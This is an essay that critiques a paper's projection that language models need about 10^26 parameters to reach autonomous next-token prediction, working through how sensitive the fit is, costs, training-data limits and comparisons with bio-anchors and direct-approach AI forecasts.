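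The scatter above 100 comes at least partly from having few observations at each count, and pooling them can fix this. In *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, a follow-up that Zhan co-wrote, Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) pooled observations by recording how often the correct token was among a model's top k candidates. They related that share to model size with a power law, which fitted well up to a k of about 1,000 but broke down at 20,000 and 30,000, for models with vocabularies of about 50,000. Pooling therefore extends the usable range perhaps tenfold but still leaves out most of the vocabulary.

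### From decay rate to model size

For the second fit, the group plotted the decay rates of the Qwen2.5 models against their sizes, with both axes logarithmic, and drew a straight line through the points. Extending it to a decay rate of 3 gave these sizes:

| Text to predict | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, law and coding | about 10^18 |
| Knowledge questions, patents, medical and academic papers | about 10^21 |
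| General English web pages | about 10^26 |

The group attributes the differences to how structured the text is. Mathematics, law and code have clear rules and formats, while specialist writing requires more knowledge and the web mixes all kinds of material.

A straight line on these axes means a = a0·(N/N0)^s, where a is the decay rate of a model with N parameters, a0 is the rate of a reference model with N0 parameters, and s is the slope. Setting a to 3 and solving for N gives N* = N0·(3/a0)^(1/s).

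If the 72-billion-parameter model has a decay rate of 1.6 on web pages, a value chosen for illustration, then reaching 3 at 10^26 parameters implies a slope of about 0.018. At that slope, a model ten times larger has a decay rate only 4% higher. The same slope gives the half-billion-parameter model a rate of 1.46. The projection therefore needs a further rise of 1.4, ten times the 0.14 rise across the measured models.

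With s at 0.018, 1/s is about 55, and the required size varies as the 55th power of 3/a0. Small errors become enormous:

| Change to the illustrative case | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| None | 10^26 |
| Slope 20% higher | 10^23.5 |
| Slope 20% lower | 10^29.8 |
| Decay rate of the 72-billion model 1.65 instead of 1.6 | 10^25.3 |
| Decay rate of the 72-billion model 1.55 instead of 1.6 | 10^26.8 |
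| Decay rate rises by equal amounts, not equal percentages | 10^33 |

A 20% error in the slope would be easy to make. If the line joined only the smallest and largest models, mismeasuring the smallest one's decay rate by 0.026 would cause it. The resulting range, from 10^23.5 to 10^29.8, spans more than six orders of magnitude. If the slopes for specialist writing and general web text are both that uncertain, the range is wide enough to cover the difference between them.

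The last row of the table concerns the choice of axes. A straight line on two logarithmic axes means that each tenfold increase in size raises the decay rate by the same percentage, so the absolute gains keep growing. If each tenfold increase instead raised the rate by the same amount, the line would be straight with only the size axis logarithmic. Both curves can pass through 1.46 at half a billion parameters and 1.6 at 72 billion, and between those sizes they differ by at most 0.002, which is too little for any realistic measurement to detect. But the curve with constant percentage gains reaches 3 at 10^26 parameters, while the curve with constant absolute gains reaches it at 10^33.

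Results from Yue and colleagues give some reason to prefer equal amounts. Across 24 models in four families, they found that the negative logarithm of the top-k share falls as a power of model size, for k from 1 to 100. When the top k includes most of the correct tokens, this quantity nearly equals the share of correct tokens outside the top k. The exponent grows with k, from less than 0.1 at k = 1 to almost 0.2 at k = 100.

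If the share outside the top 10 falls as N^(−u) and the share outside the top 100 falls as N^(−v), with v larger than u, then the ratio of the first share to the second grows by a factor of 10^(v−u) each time N grows tenfold. If the counts between 10 and 100 follow a power law, their decay rate is 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, so it rises by a fixed amount, v − u, with every tenfold increase in N. Yue and colleagues did not draw this conclusion, and it relies on an approximation, but it suggests that the line behind the 10^26 figure curves the wrong way.

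### The bend that the projection leaves out

Even the measured points do not all lie on the line, though those for factual questions and coding came closest. On the other tasks, the curve bent downwards as the models grew, so the largest models gained less than a straight line would predict. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the line would "seriously overestimate" the performance of larger models if the bend persists, but they kept it from what they call an "optimistic perspective".

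The paper argues that current data and training techniques are good enough for small models but hold back those with 32 or 72 billion parameters, and that better training could return large models to the line. It also compares a dozen model families, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and finds that newer models tend to do better. The paper takes this as a sign that any overestimate will shrink over time.

The diagnosis is plausible. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) studied how size and data interact in two large sets of training runs, and fitted the training loss with (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are fitted constants. If N grows while D stays fixed, A/N^α shrinks toward zero but B/D^β does not, so the loss levels off above E. Increasing both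 together lowered the loss by more than the sum of the separate gains. The curve for a series of models that grows in size faster than in data should therefore bend much as the group saw.

The remedy is less convincing. Better training would presumably help small models too, which would raise the whole line instead of straightening it. Newer models beat older ones of similar size, but this is evidence about the line's height, not its slope. A projection that relies on future breakthroughs in training is also no longer about models built as they are now.

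Accounting for the downward bend raises the projected parameter count, possibly without limit. If the slope starts at the illustrative value of 0.018 at 72 billion parameters and shrinks by 3% with each tenfold increase in size, the decay rate reaches 3 at about 10^31 parameters. If the slope shrinks by 5% each time, the rate reaches 3 at 10^40 parameters. Above about 6.4%, the gains add up to too little for the rate ever to reach 3. The starting slope of 0.018 is also generous, because a straight line fitted to a curve that bends downward is steeper than the curve at its upper end, where the extrapolation begins.

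### A ceiling set by the text

More data would not necessarily remove the bend, because the text itself may limit the decay rate. As with Shannon's letters, even a predictor that used the true probabilities would often fail, and its failure counts would depend only on the text. As real models approach the true probabilities, their decay rate approaches the text's rate. If the text's rate is below 3, the line will not reach 3 at any model size.

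Personal names show how this could happen. Suppose a web page introduces a stranger by name, nothing earlier hints at the name, and the r-th most common name occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/r. The best possible guesser tries the names in order of frequency, so its chance of exactly x failures also falls roughly as 1/x until the names run out, which is a decay rate of about 1. If such passages supply enough of the web's long runs of failure, they limit the overall decay rate. Product codes, dates and the opening words of a new paragraph pose the same problem to varying degrees.

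Zhan and colleagues did not estimate the decay rate of the text, so it could be above 3. A model could also get past the ceiling by storing web pages word for word, which would let it predict even the names on them. Their paper describes the web-page test as a test of whether models can memorise the information on the internet. But if models passed it this way, the 10^26 figure would partly measure the capacity needed to store web pages, which is a strange requirement for working without supervision.

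*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives the general form of the ceiling as R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y), for a task with input X and target output Y. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty the input removes. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message can lose information about something but never add any. A model works only from its input, so its output cannot carry more information about the target than the input does. The bound holds for models of every design and size.

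Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into two parts. One is information that exists but is missing from the input, such as a relevant document or a user's preferences. The other is subjective and has no fixed value. Suppose an output carries 20 bits of uncertainty and the prompt settles 15 of them, so R* is 0.75. If a document could settle three more and the last two depend on taste, retrieving the document would raise the ceiling, R*, to its maximum of 0.9.

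Missing information and subjectivity can each lower a task's ceiling. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified programs involve neither, so their ceiling is 1. Factual questions and medical diagnosis may lack information, but more context or tests can supply it. Creative writing and open-ended advice have a subjective part that more information can't remove. As an illustration, Majumdar looked at benchmarks where the best models' scores had bunched together, a sign that progress had stalled. Among these, the top scores were nearly perfect on all the mathematics benchmarks but well below the maximum on most of the writing benchmarks. This fits the theory, though weaknesses that the models share could produce the same pattern.

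The order of the group's results also fits, with mathematics, law and coding needing the fewest parameters and general web text the most. But as Majumdar points out, a coding task has a ceiling of 1 only if any working program counts. The Survival Game ranks the tokens of one reference answer, which imposes a ceiling on coding that the task itself does not have.

Majumdar's R* cannot be converted into a maximum decay rate because the two measure different things. In the earlier example, one token follows 99% of the time and 10,000 others share the rest. Little uncertainty remains, yet the failure count has a standard deviation of about 575. By contrast, if every next word were equally likely to be any of four, much uncertainty would remain at each step, but a good guesser would never fail more than three times. Whether web text has a decay rate above or below 3 depends on how its unlikely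 continuations are distributed, which has to be measured.

The ceiling is also narrower than it seems, because it limits only how well a model can reproduce a particular target. Majumdar's lower bound on a model's failure rate weakens as more answers count as acceptable. If the ceiling is what keeps models below 3 on web text, larger models would keep failing the Survival Game, but that wouldn't mean they were any less able to write.

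### What the line holds fixed

The Qwen2.5 models on the line come from one developer and one generation, so the fit describes the effect of size when little else changes. With a slope as small as 0.018, almost any other improvement matches a very large increase in size. A training method that raised every model's decay rate by 10% would have the same effect as giving each model 200 times as many parameters. In the illustrative case, it would reduce the required size from 10^26 to about 10^23.7 parameters.

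A new method can also change the slope. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) describes models that start small and gain parameters during training. Their loss fell with computing power at a better exponent than ordinary models' loss did, so their advantage widened with scale. The researchers then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times as much computing power as the largest run in the fit, and its loss matched the predicted curve or fell slightly below it. Nobody knows whether the method would do the same for decay rates. If some method doubled the decay-rate slope to 0.036, the projection would fall from 10^26 parameters to about 10^18.4.

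*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), a review written for physicists, warns against treating such exponents as laws of nature. The exponents can depend on how a network learns and how its developers prepared the data, and even the power-law form may be an artefact of fits that considered too few alternatives.

The line does not reflect written reasoning, because the measured models ranked the next token without working anything out first. This is also why they looked so weak at school arithmetic. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training. One of these, letting models spend more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer, brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.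 The report adds that more computing power in the initial training was still helping, so size still matters but is now one of several ways to improve models.

In Majumdar's terms, tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter also add information to the input, which raises the ceiling if the missing information exists somewhere. A model that can look up a company's address does not need parameters to store it. Tools would help little with predicting the next word of a stranger's web page, which is another reason to doubt that the test measures the ability to work alone.

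Slow progress on single tokens can also produce fast progress on whole answers. Yue and colleagues show this with a simple model in which an answer succeeds only if every token is right, and each token is right or wrong independently of the others. In this model, raising per-token accuracy from 99% to 99.8%, a change barely visible on a chart of token-level scores, raises the chance of getting a 200-token answer entirely right from 13% to 67%.

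### How far scaling fits have held up

Fits of this general kind can be very accurate when extrapolated moderately far. Before training its largest model, the open-model project Marin published a forecast of the model's loss, made with 300 times less computing power than the training run used. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a page accompanying one of the smaller models. *Predict before you train* (2026) did something similar for models of particle collisions, as did *InfoLaw* (2026) for language models trained on mixtures of data of varying quality.

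Predictions of test scores have been much worse. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used Marin's models to forecast accuracy on the GSM8K school math problems. The largest model scored 25.9%. A standard fit to smaller models' accuracy predicted 12 points less, even when it included models trained with a tenth of the largest model's compute. Small models score close to zero, which leaves no trend to extend. The paper therefore gave the models part of the answer as a hint, fit accuracy against both model size and the amount of help, and then set the help to zero to predict accuracy without hints. Over several model families and three benchmarks, this cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

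| Source | Quantity predicted | Distance beyond the fitted models | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin | Loss | Run used 300 times the forecast's computing power | Within 0.2% |
| *Predict before you train* | Loss | Up to 113 times the computing power | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at most |
| *InfoLaw* | Loss | Larger models, up to 7 billion parameters | 0.15% on average, 0.96% at most |
| Videau and colleagues | Loss | About 10 times the computing power | 0.7% with their formula, 5.2% with the usual one |
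| van Adrichem and colleagues, standard fit | GSM8K accuracy | 10 times the computing power | 12 points |
| van Adrichem and colleagues, with hints | GSM8K accuracy | 1,000 times the computing power | Under 3 points |

Videau and colleagues show how much the choice of formula matters. The usual formula, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, adds separate terms for size and data, while theirs has one extra exponent that lets the two interact. Both fitted the existing runs well, with an R² above 0.99, but on three larger runs the usual formula's error was seven times as large as theirs. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that its own formula did substantially better than Chinchilla's on seven runs that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much computing power as the fitted ones.

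Even with the right formula, chance differences between training runs limit how far a fitted curve can be extrapolated. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and predicted larger ones well across about an order of magnitude. When they repeated the fit with independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out. Far from the data, a forecast becomes mostly an estimate of the irreducible loss, the level at which the curve flattens, and that estimate is unreliable until the curve starts to flatten. The measured models may also be too far below the ceiling on the decay rate to show where it is.

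The decay rate has no comparable record of successful forecasts. The closest thing to a test is the bend, where models with 32 and 72 billion parameters fell short of the trend set by smaller models.

The next table compares three curves that pass through the same illustrative decay rates at half a billion and 72 billion parameters. One is the group's straight line, one rises by equal amounts, and one levels off towards an illustrative ceiling of 2.2.

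| Parameters | Straight line on logarithmic axes | Equal amounts | Ceiling of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.46 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| 6 billion | 1.53 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 72 billion | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 10^13 | 1.75 | 1.74 | 1.71 |
| 10^26 | 3.00 | 2.56 | 2.06 |

All three curves put a model with 10^13 parameters, about 140 times as many as the largest measured model, at the Limited Level. At 10^26 parameters, only the group's line reaches the Autonomous Level, and a curve with a ceiling of 2.2 does not reach it at any size.

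## Turning a parameter count into money and years

Zhan and colleagues expressed 10^26 parameters as a price, a waiting time and a number of human brains. The price covers only the processors needed to hold the model in memory, and leaves out the cost of training and running it. They chose Nvidia's H100, an AI processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Their result implies 4 bytes per parameter, so 10^26 parameters need 4 × 10^26 bytes of memory, or 5 × 10^15 processors. At $30,000 each, these cost $1.5 × 10^20, about 40 million times Apple's market value of $3.7 trillion in February 2025.

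To estimate the waiting time, they assumed that the largest trainable model has 10^12 (a trillion) parameters. They also assumed that chip performance doubles every 18 months, their version of Moore's Law, and that model size can double with it at little extra cost. Growing from 10^12 to 10^26 parameters takes 46.5 doublings, which at 18 months each is about 70 years.

The same arithmetic works for the smaller sizes that they projected for other kinds of text:

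| Text to predict | Parameters | H100s | Price | Price relative to Apple | Doublings | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, law and coding | 10^18 | 50 million | $1.5 trillion | 0.4 times | 19.9 | 30 |
| Knowledge questions, patents, medical and academic papers | 10^21 | 50 billion | $1.5 × 10^15 | 400 times | 29.9 | 45 |
| General English web pages | 10^26 | 5 × 10^15 | $1.5 × 10^20 | 40 million times | 46.5 | 70 |

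The paper gives about 40 years for the middle row, but 40 years of doubling would reach only about 10^20 parameters. It also gives a price only for the last row. The processors for the first row would cost less than half of Apple's market value, a very different picture from the 40 million times in the last row.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. At that rate, Anthropic would need about 37 years to pay for the first row and nearly four billion years to pay for the last. Money is no longer the main obstacle by the last row, because 5 × 10^15 H100s at 700 watts each would draw about 20 times as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

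### How errors carry through

The estimate assumes a fixed price of $1.50 per million parameters, so if the parameter count is wrong, the total price is wrong by the same factor. In the illustrative case from the previous section, a 20% error in the slope put the projection anywhere from 10^23.5 to 10^29.8 parameters. The total price would then range from about 130,000 times to about 260 billion times the value of Apple.

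The choice of 4 bytes matters much less. Developers often store finished models with 16, 8 or even 4 bits per parameter instead of 32, with some loss of accuracy. Using 4 bits cuts the price by a factor of eight, to 5 million Apples, and saves three doublings, or four and a half years.

The waiting time looks steadier because it depends on the logarithm of the size. Each factor of ten changes the wait by only five years, so the same range of slopes gives 57 to 89 years. The doubling time has a larger effect. If chip performance doubled every two years instead of every 18 months, the wait would be 93 years.

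### Training the model

Leaving out training makes the price far too low. In 2022, DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model suggested that a fixed amount of training computation produces the best model when there are about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Training a model with N parameters therefore takes about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations.

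Training a model with 10^26 parameters would take 1.2 × 10^54 operations. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so the 5 × 10^15 H100s that can hold the model would take about 8 × 10^15 years to train it, even at full speed.

The training text doesn't exist either. The 10^26-parameter model would need 2 × 10^27 tokens. If eight billion people each wrote 20,000 tokens a day, they would need 34 billion years to produce that much. Writing enough for even the 10^18-parameter model would take them about 340 years.

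The 20-token rule describes efficient training and isn't a minimum. A developer could train the 10^26-parameter model on, say, 20 trillion tokens, which would take 1.2 × 10^40 operations. But the largest measured models fell below the group's straight line, most likely because they had more parameters without more training text.

The 70-year figure has the same problem. Doubling a chip's performance lets a developer train a model twice as large only if the amount of text stays the same. If the text grows in proportion to the model, computation grows with the square of the model's size, so each doubling of performance allows a model only 1.4 times as large, and the wait becomes 140 years. The straight line therefore depends on developers overcoming the shortage of training data, but the 70-year figure is correct only if they never add any. Both could be true only if new methods extracted far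 more from the same text. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that training such large models on limited data would take a breakthrough.

Running the model would be expensive too. If it used all 10^26 parameters for every token, at about two operations per parameter, it would need about 2 × 10^26 operations to write each token.

### Parameters, neurons and synapses

Zhan and colleagues also compare 10^26 parameters with the neurons in all human brains. They multiply 10^11 neurons per brain by 10^10 people to get 10^21, and conclude that the model would be 10^5 times larger.

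Most parameters in a neural network set the strength of a connection between two artificial neurons, so a parameter is more like a synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another, than like a neuron. A human brain has very roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. With the group's rounded population, humanity has 10^24 to 10^25 synapses, and the model would have 10 to 100 times as many parameters.

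The corrected ratio is still large, but it doesn't support the paper's further claim that the model's computational complexity would far exceed the capacity of the human species. Computing capacity also depends on how often each connection operates, and nobody knows how many parameters are equivalent to one synapse. A single brain can do general tasks, so the total for all of humanity is an odd comparison. Forecasters who start from a single brain get much smaller figures.

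### What better algorithms could change

The 70-year timeline assumes that only hardware improves. Training methods improve too, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how quickly. It first puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, which allows comparisons between models that never took the same tests. It then models capability as k·ln F + b, where F is the number of training operations, k is the benefit of extra computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms.

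The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family the training recipe stayed the same, so differences in capability came from the amount of computation. The average k was 0.168, and among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain. The annual factor ranged from 1 (no improvement) to 50, depending on the Llama family. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the highest values, which came from the newest family. They also had too little data to check whether efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs.

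The next table applies their range to the 10^26-parameter projection. Every row after the first uses the 20-token rule and starts from a trillion-parameter model.

| What improves | Years to the equivalent of 10^26 parameters |
|---|---|
| Chips, with a fixed amount of text (the group's case) | 70 |
| Chips, with text growing in proportion to size | 140 |
| Chips, and algorithms by a factor of 6 a year | 29 |
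| Chips, and algorithms by a factor of 50 a year | 15 |

These figures show that the assumption about algorithms, which the group left out, matters more than any assumption it included. They are not forecasts, since nobody knows whether a sixfold annual gain could last for decades.

There is good reason to doubt that the discount applies in full to web text. Bojie Li of the start-up Pine AI tested open models on obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known universities. Among 96 models with known release dates, newer ones recalled no more than older ones of the same size. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the analysis and found serious faults elsewhere in it, but they still found this result. They add that over the same period, models of a given size often improved dramatically on tests of skills such as coding.

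So better algorithms seem to reduce the number of parameters needed for a skill, but not the number needed to store rare facts. Because predicting web pages takes a lot of rare facts, the 10^26 figure may be harder to reduce than the 10^18 figure for mathematics, law and coding.

### Model sizes and training computation in 2026

The size of leading models has not changed much since the group took a trillion parameters as its starting point. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has a trillion. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that training took roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors and that the model uses only 49 billion of its parameters for any one token. This design, called a mixture of experts, cuts the computation needed to run a model by a factor of about 20 compared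 with using every parameter. It would not lower the group's price, because all the parameters still have to be in memory.

| Model | Parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | Published |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Published |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion or 1.5 trillion | Disputed outside estimates |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.1 trillion | Outside estimate, very uncertain |

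OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models. Li estimated them by testing the models on his obscure facts, reasoning that a model's capacity to store facts grows with its parameter count, and got 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. Benjamin and Lawrence found that his code had replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to his paper, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate to 1.5 trillion. They regard the gap as evidence that the method is fragile, and don't present their own number as the true size. The dispute hardly matters for the projection, because starting from 9.7 trillion instead of 1.5 trillion would shorten the wait by only about four years.

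10^26 also appears in AI news and regulation, where it refers to the number of operations used to train a model. Under the 20-token rule, 10^26 operations would train a model with about 9 × 10^11 parameters, so mistaking 10^26 operations for 10^26 parameters overstates the model's size by a factor of about 10^14.

The confusion is easy to make because companies and lawmakers use 10^26 operations as a threshold. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on this threshold. Anthropic called 10^26 operations a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53, an AI safety law, but has recommended 10^25 since June 2026.

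The company lowered the number because training a capable model now takes less computation than the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), these included models that set performance records, and Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. Generating a single token with the hypothetical 10^26-parameter model would take more than twice as much computation as training one of these models.

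"Most" allows for exceptions. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. McCandlish maintains that computing power is still essential to AI research. Kaplan's disclosure therefore shows that a model's training computation is a poor guide to what it can do, but not that scale has stopped mattering.

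Anthropic's figures also show models becoming more capable with almost no improvement in next-token prediction, the kind of prediction from which Zhan and colleagues derived 10^26. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the company's pretraining losses, which measure how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. The OpenAI comparison is weaker evidence because its index scores came from differing test set-ups, while one company measured all three Sonnet models.

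## Comparing the figure with other projections

Several forecasters have estimated how much scale general capability needs, using very different starting points. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, based her estimate on the human brain. In 2023 the research institute Epoch AI based its estimate on how long a reader would need to tell a model's writing from a person's. In 2025 two computational scientists, Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi, based theirs on how slowly prediction error falls as models grow.

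The other projections are in training operations or multiples of today's scale, so comparing them with 10^26 parameters requires a conversion. Under the 20-token rule from the previous section, training the 10^26-parameter model would take about 10^54 operations.

### Biological anchors

Comparing computers with the brain is an old way to forecast AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) says that Open Philanthropy asked Cotra to report on when human-level AI would arrive. Moravec had considered how many operations a brain performs each second, whereas Cotra considered how many it would take to train an equivalent system.

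Cotra's central estimate for the brain was about 10^15 operations per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain would perform about 10^24 operations by age 30. This was her lowest anchor, and she gave it little weight. Developers have since trained many models with more than 10^24 operations.

Her highest anchor was the total computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, nearly all of it in nematode worms. She put it at about 10^41 operations, though Alexander's later retrospective gives 10^45.

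The anchors in between multiply three quantities, F × H × S. F is the number of operations a brain-like model performs per second of experience. H is the horizon, the number of seconds the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. S is the number of rounds of feedback it needs, which Cotra estimated from how data requirements grow with model size. With illustrative round values of F = 10^16 and S = 10^15, a one-second horizon gives 10^31 operations, an hour gives about 4 × 10^34, and a year gives about 3 × 10^38.

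Weighting all the anchors gave a median of about 10^35 operations with 2020 algorithms. By the 20-token rule, that would train a model with about 3 × 10^16 parameters. Even her evolution anchor is about ten trillion times smaller than the computation needed to train a model with 10^26 parameters.

Cotra then estimated how quickly developers would gain access to that much computation, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she moved that date to 2040. She had lowered the level of capability she required, to something closer to automating AI research, and she found short horizons more plausible than before. She attributed the change more to further thought and discussion than to events.

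### Which inputs went wrong

Alexander returned to the forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a 2025 comparison by John Crox. Crox had checked Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model against Epoch's data. Cotra and Davidson had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation fairly accurately, but they had not accounted for longer training runs. Their serious mistake was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%.

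Multiplying the growth in computation by the growth in efficiency gives the growth in "effective" computation. Epoch's data put this at 10.7-fold a year. Davidson's model had assumed about 2.5-fold. (Alexander's article gives the expected growth as 3.6-fold, but that is Epoch's figure for hardware alone.) GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020, so 10^35 was 12 orders of magnitude away. Simple division then comes close to both the old forecast and the new one:

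| Assumed growth in effective computation | Growth per year | Years to grow 10^12-fold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's original inputs | 2.5-fold | 30 | 2050 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 1.7-fold a year | 3.2-fold | 24 | 2044 |
| The same, with algorithms improving threefold a year | 5.8-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| All of Epoch's figures | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Crox's full recalculation, which includes AI speeding up its own development, gives 2030. Correcting the algorithmic input alone accounts for 14 of the 18 years' difference between the first and last rows.

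The 1.7-fold rate in the second row comes from the main study Cotra relied on, in which Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because nobody has built one, so researchers can't optimise for it directly as they can for a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Alexander thinks AlexNet was a misleading guide because matching it was easy and researchers had already found most of the savings, while work at the frontier still had plenty of room to improve.

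Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method. He did not trust the anchors, and he expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such shift had happened by early 2026. He adds that the most plausible anchor, a brain with a horizon of hours to days, gives nearly the same date on its own as all the anchors combined, because the extreme ones cancel out.

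The cancellation shows that using nematodes did little to distort the median, but it doesn't show that the remaining anchor is right. It is also debatable whether a new approach has arrived, since models that reason at length before answering changed how developers turn computation into results. More importantly, events since 2020 have tested Cotra's growth rates but not her estimated requirement of 10^35, which nobody can check until some system meets the target.

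The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist's criticism has held up better. He argued that a seemingly complicated model can depend on one or two inputs, and mentioned the thin evidence on algorithms almost in passing. Cotra had offered tools for varying the inputs, but her forecast still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attributed this overconfidence to her use of single values for inputs that should have been ranges. The 10^26 projection has the same fault in a worse form, because Zhan and colleagues published no range at all.

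### The direct approach

To avoid guessing from biology, Epoch's Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu used a "direct approach". They estimated the computation needed to train a model whose writing a trained expert could not tell from a person's over a long stretch of text. If a model could write whole scientific papers that pass as a researcher's, it could presumably do much of the work that goes into writing them.

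*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, an explanation of the method, treats the judge as someone running a statistical test while reading. Each token is slight evidence that the writer is a person or a machine, and the judge keeps reading until the accumulated evidence is strong enough to be confident. If the model predicts human text almost perfectly, each token provides little evidence, so the judge has to read for a long time.

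The evidence per token comes from the model's training loss. The Chinchilla formula for that loss is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) gives DeepMind's exponents as 0.34 for size and 0.28 for data, and reports that a later reanalysis changed them to 0.35 and 0.37. With more digits, the reanalysed formula is L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

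If E is the unpredictability of human text, then the reducible loss, L − E, is the average evidence per token that human writing did not come from the model. To go from even odds to 100 to 1, an ideal judge needs ln 100, or 4.6, units of evidence, which takes 4.6/(L − E) tokens. Halving the reducible loss therefore doubles the number of tokens needed.

For a model with 10^12 parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, the reducible loss is about 0.061, so an ideal judge needs only 76 tokens. A human judge can't calculate exact probabilities and needs more. Suppose it takes a human 50 times as much text, in this case about 3,800 tokens. The next table turns the calculation round and shows how large a model must be to last a given length:

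| Text before the judge is sure | Human judge (50 times slower) | Ideal judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 10^10.4 parameters; 10^22.8 operations | 10^15.1 parameters; 10^32.4 operations |
| 10,000 tokens | 10^13.2 parameters; 10^28.4 operations | 10^18.0 parameters; 10^38.0 operations |
| 100,000 tokens | 10^16.0 parameters; 10^34.1 operations | 10^20.8 parameters; 10^43.6 operations |

The method's answer depends on the chosen length and judge, and Barnett and Besiroglu published it with a model that lets users adjust the inputs. For a short book and a human judge, the illustrative inputs give about 10^34 operations, close to Cotra's 10^35. Convergence Analysis, a research group that wrote a guide to the method, also noted that the default versions of the two forecasts differ less than they first seem to. This agreement is only mildly reassuring, because choosing a different judge changes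 the result by almost ten orders of magnitude.

The direct approach and the Survival Game both use evidence of how much better models predict the next token of human text as they grow. The two methods diverge because the direct approach subtracts E, the irreducible loss. A model that assigned every token its true probability would have no reducible loss, and no judge could distinguish its writing from a person's. In the Survival Game, the text's own decay rate would still cap that model's score, so a perfect imitator could be at the Limited Level.

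The judge also averages evidence over every token, so a few surprising words have little effect on its verdict, but they have the most effect on the Survival Game's thresholds, which depend on the longest runs of failure. If the reanalysed formula held as far as 10^26 parameters, a model of that size would have a reducible loss of 6.5 × 10^-7. Even an ideal judge would need about seven million tokens, or roughly 50 full-length books, to detect it. The same model would only just reach the Autonomous Level on the straight line that Zhan and colleagues drew.

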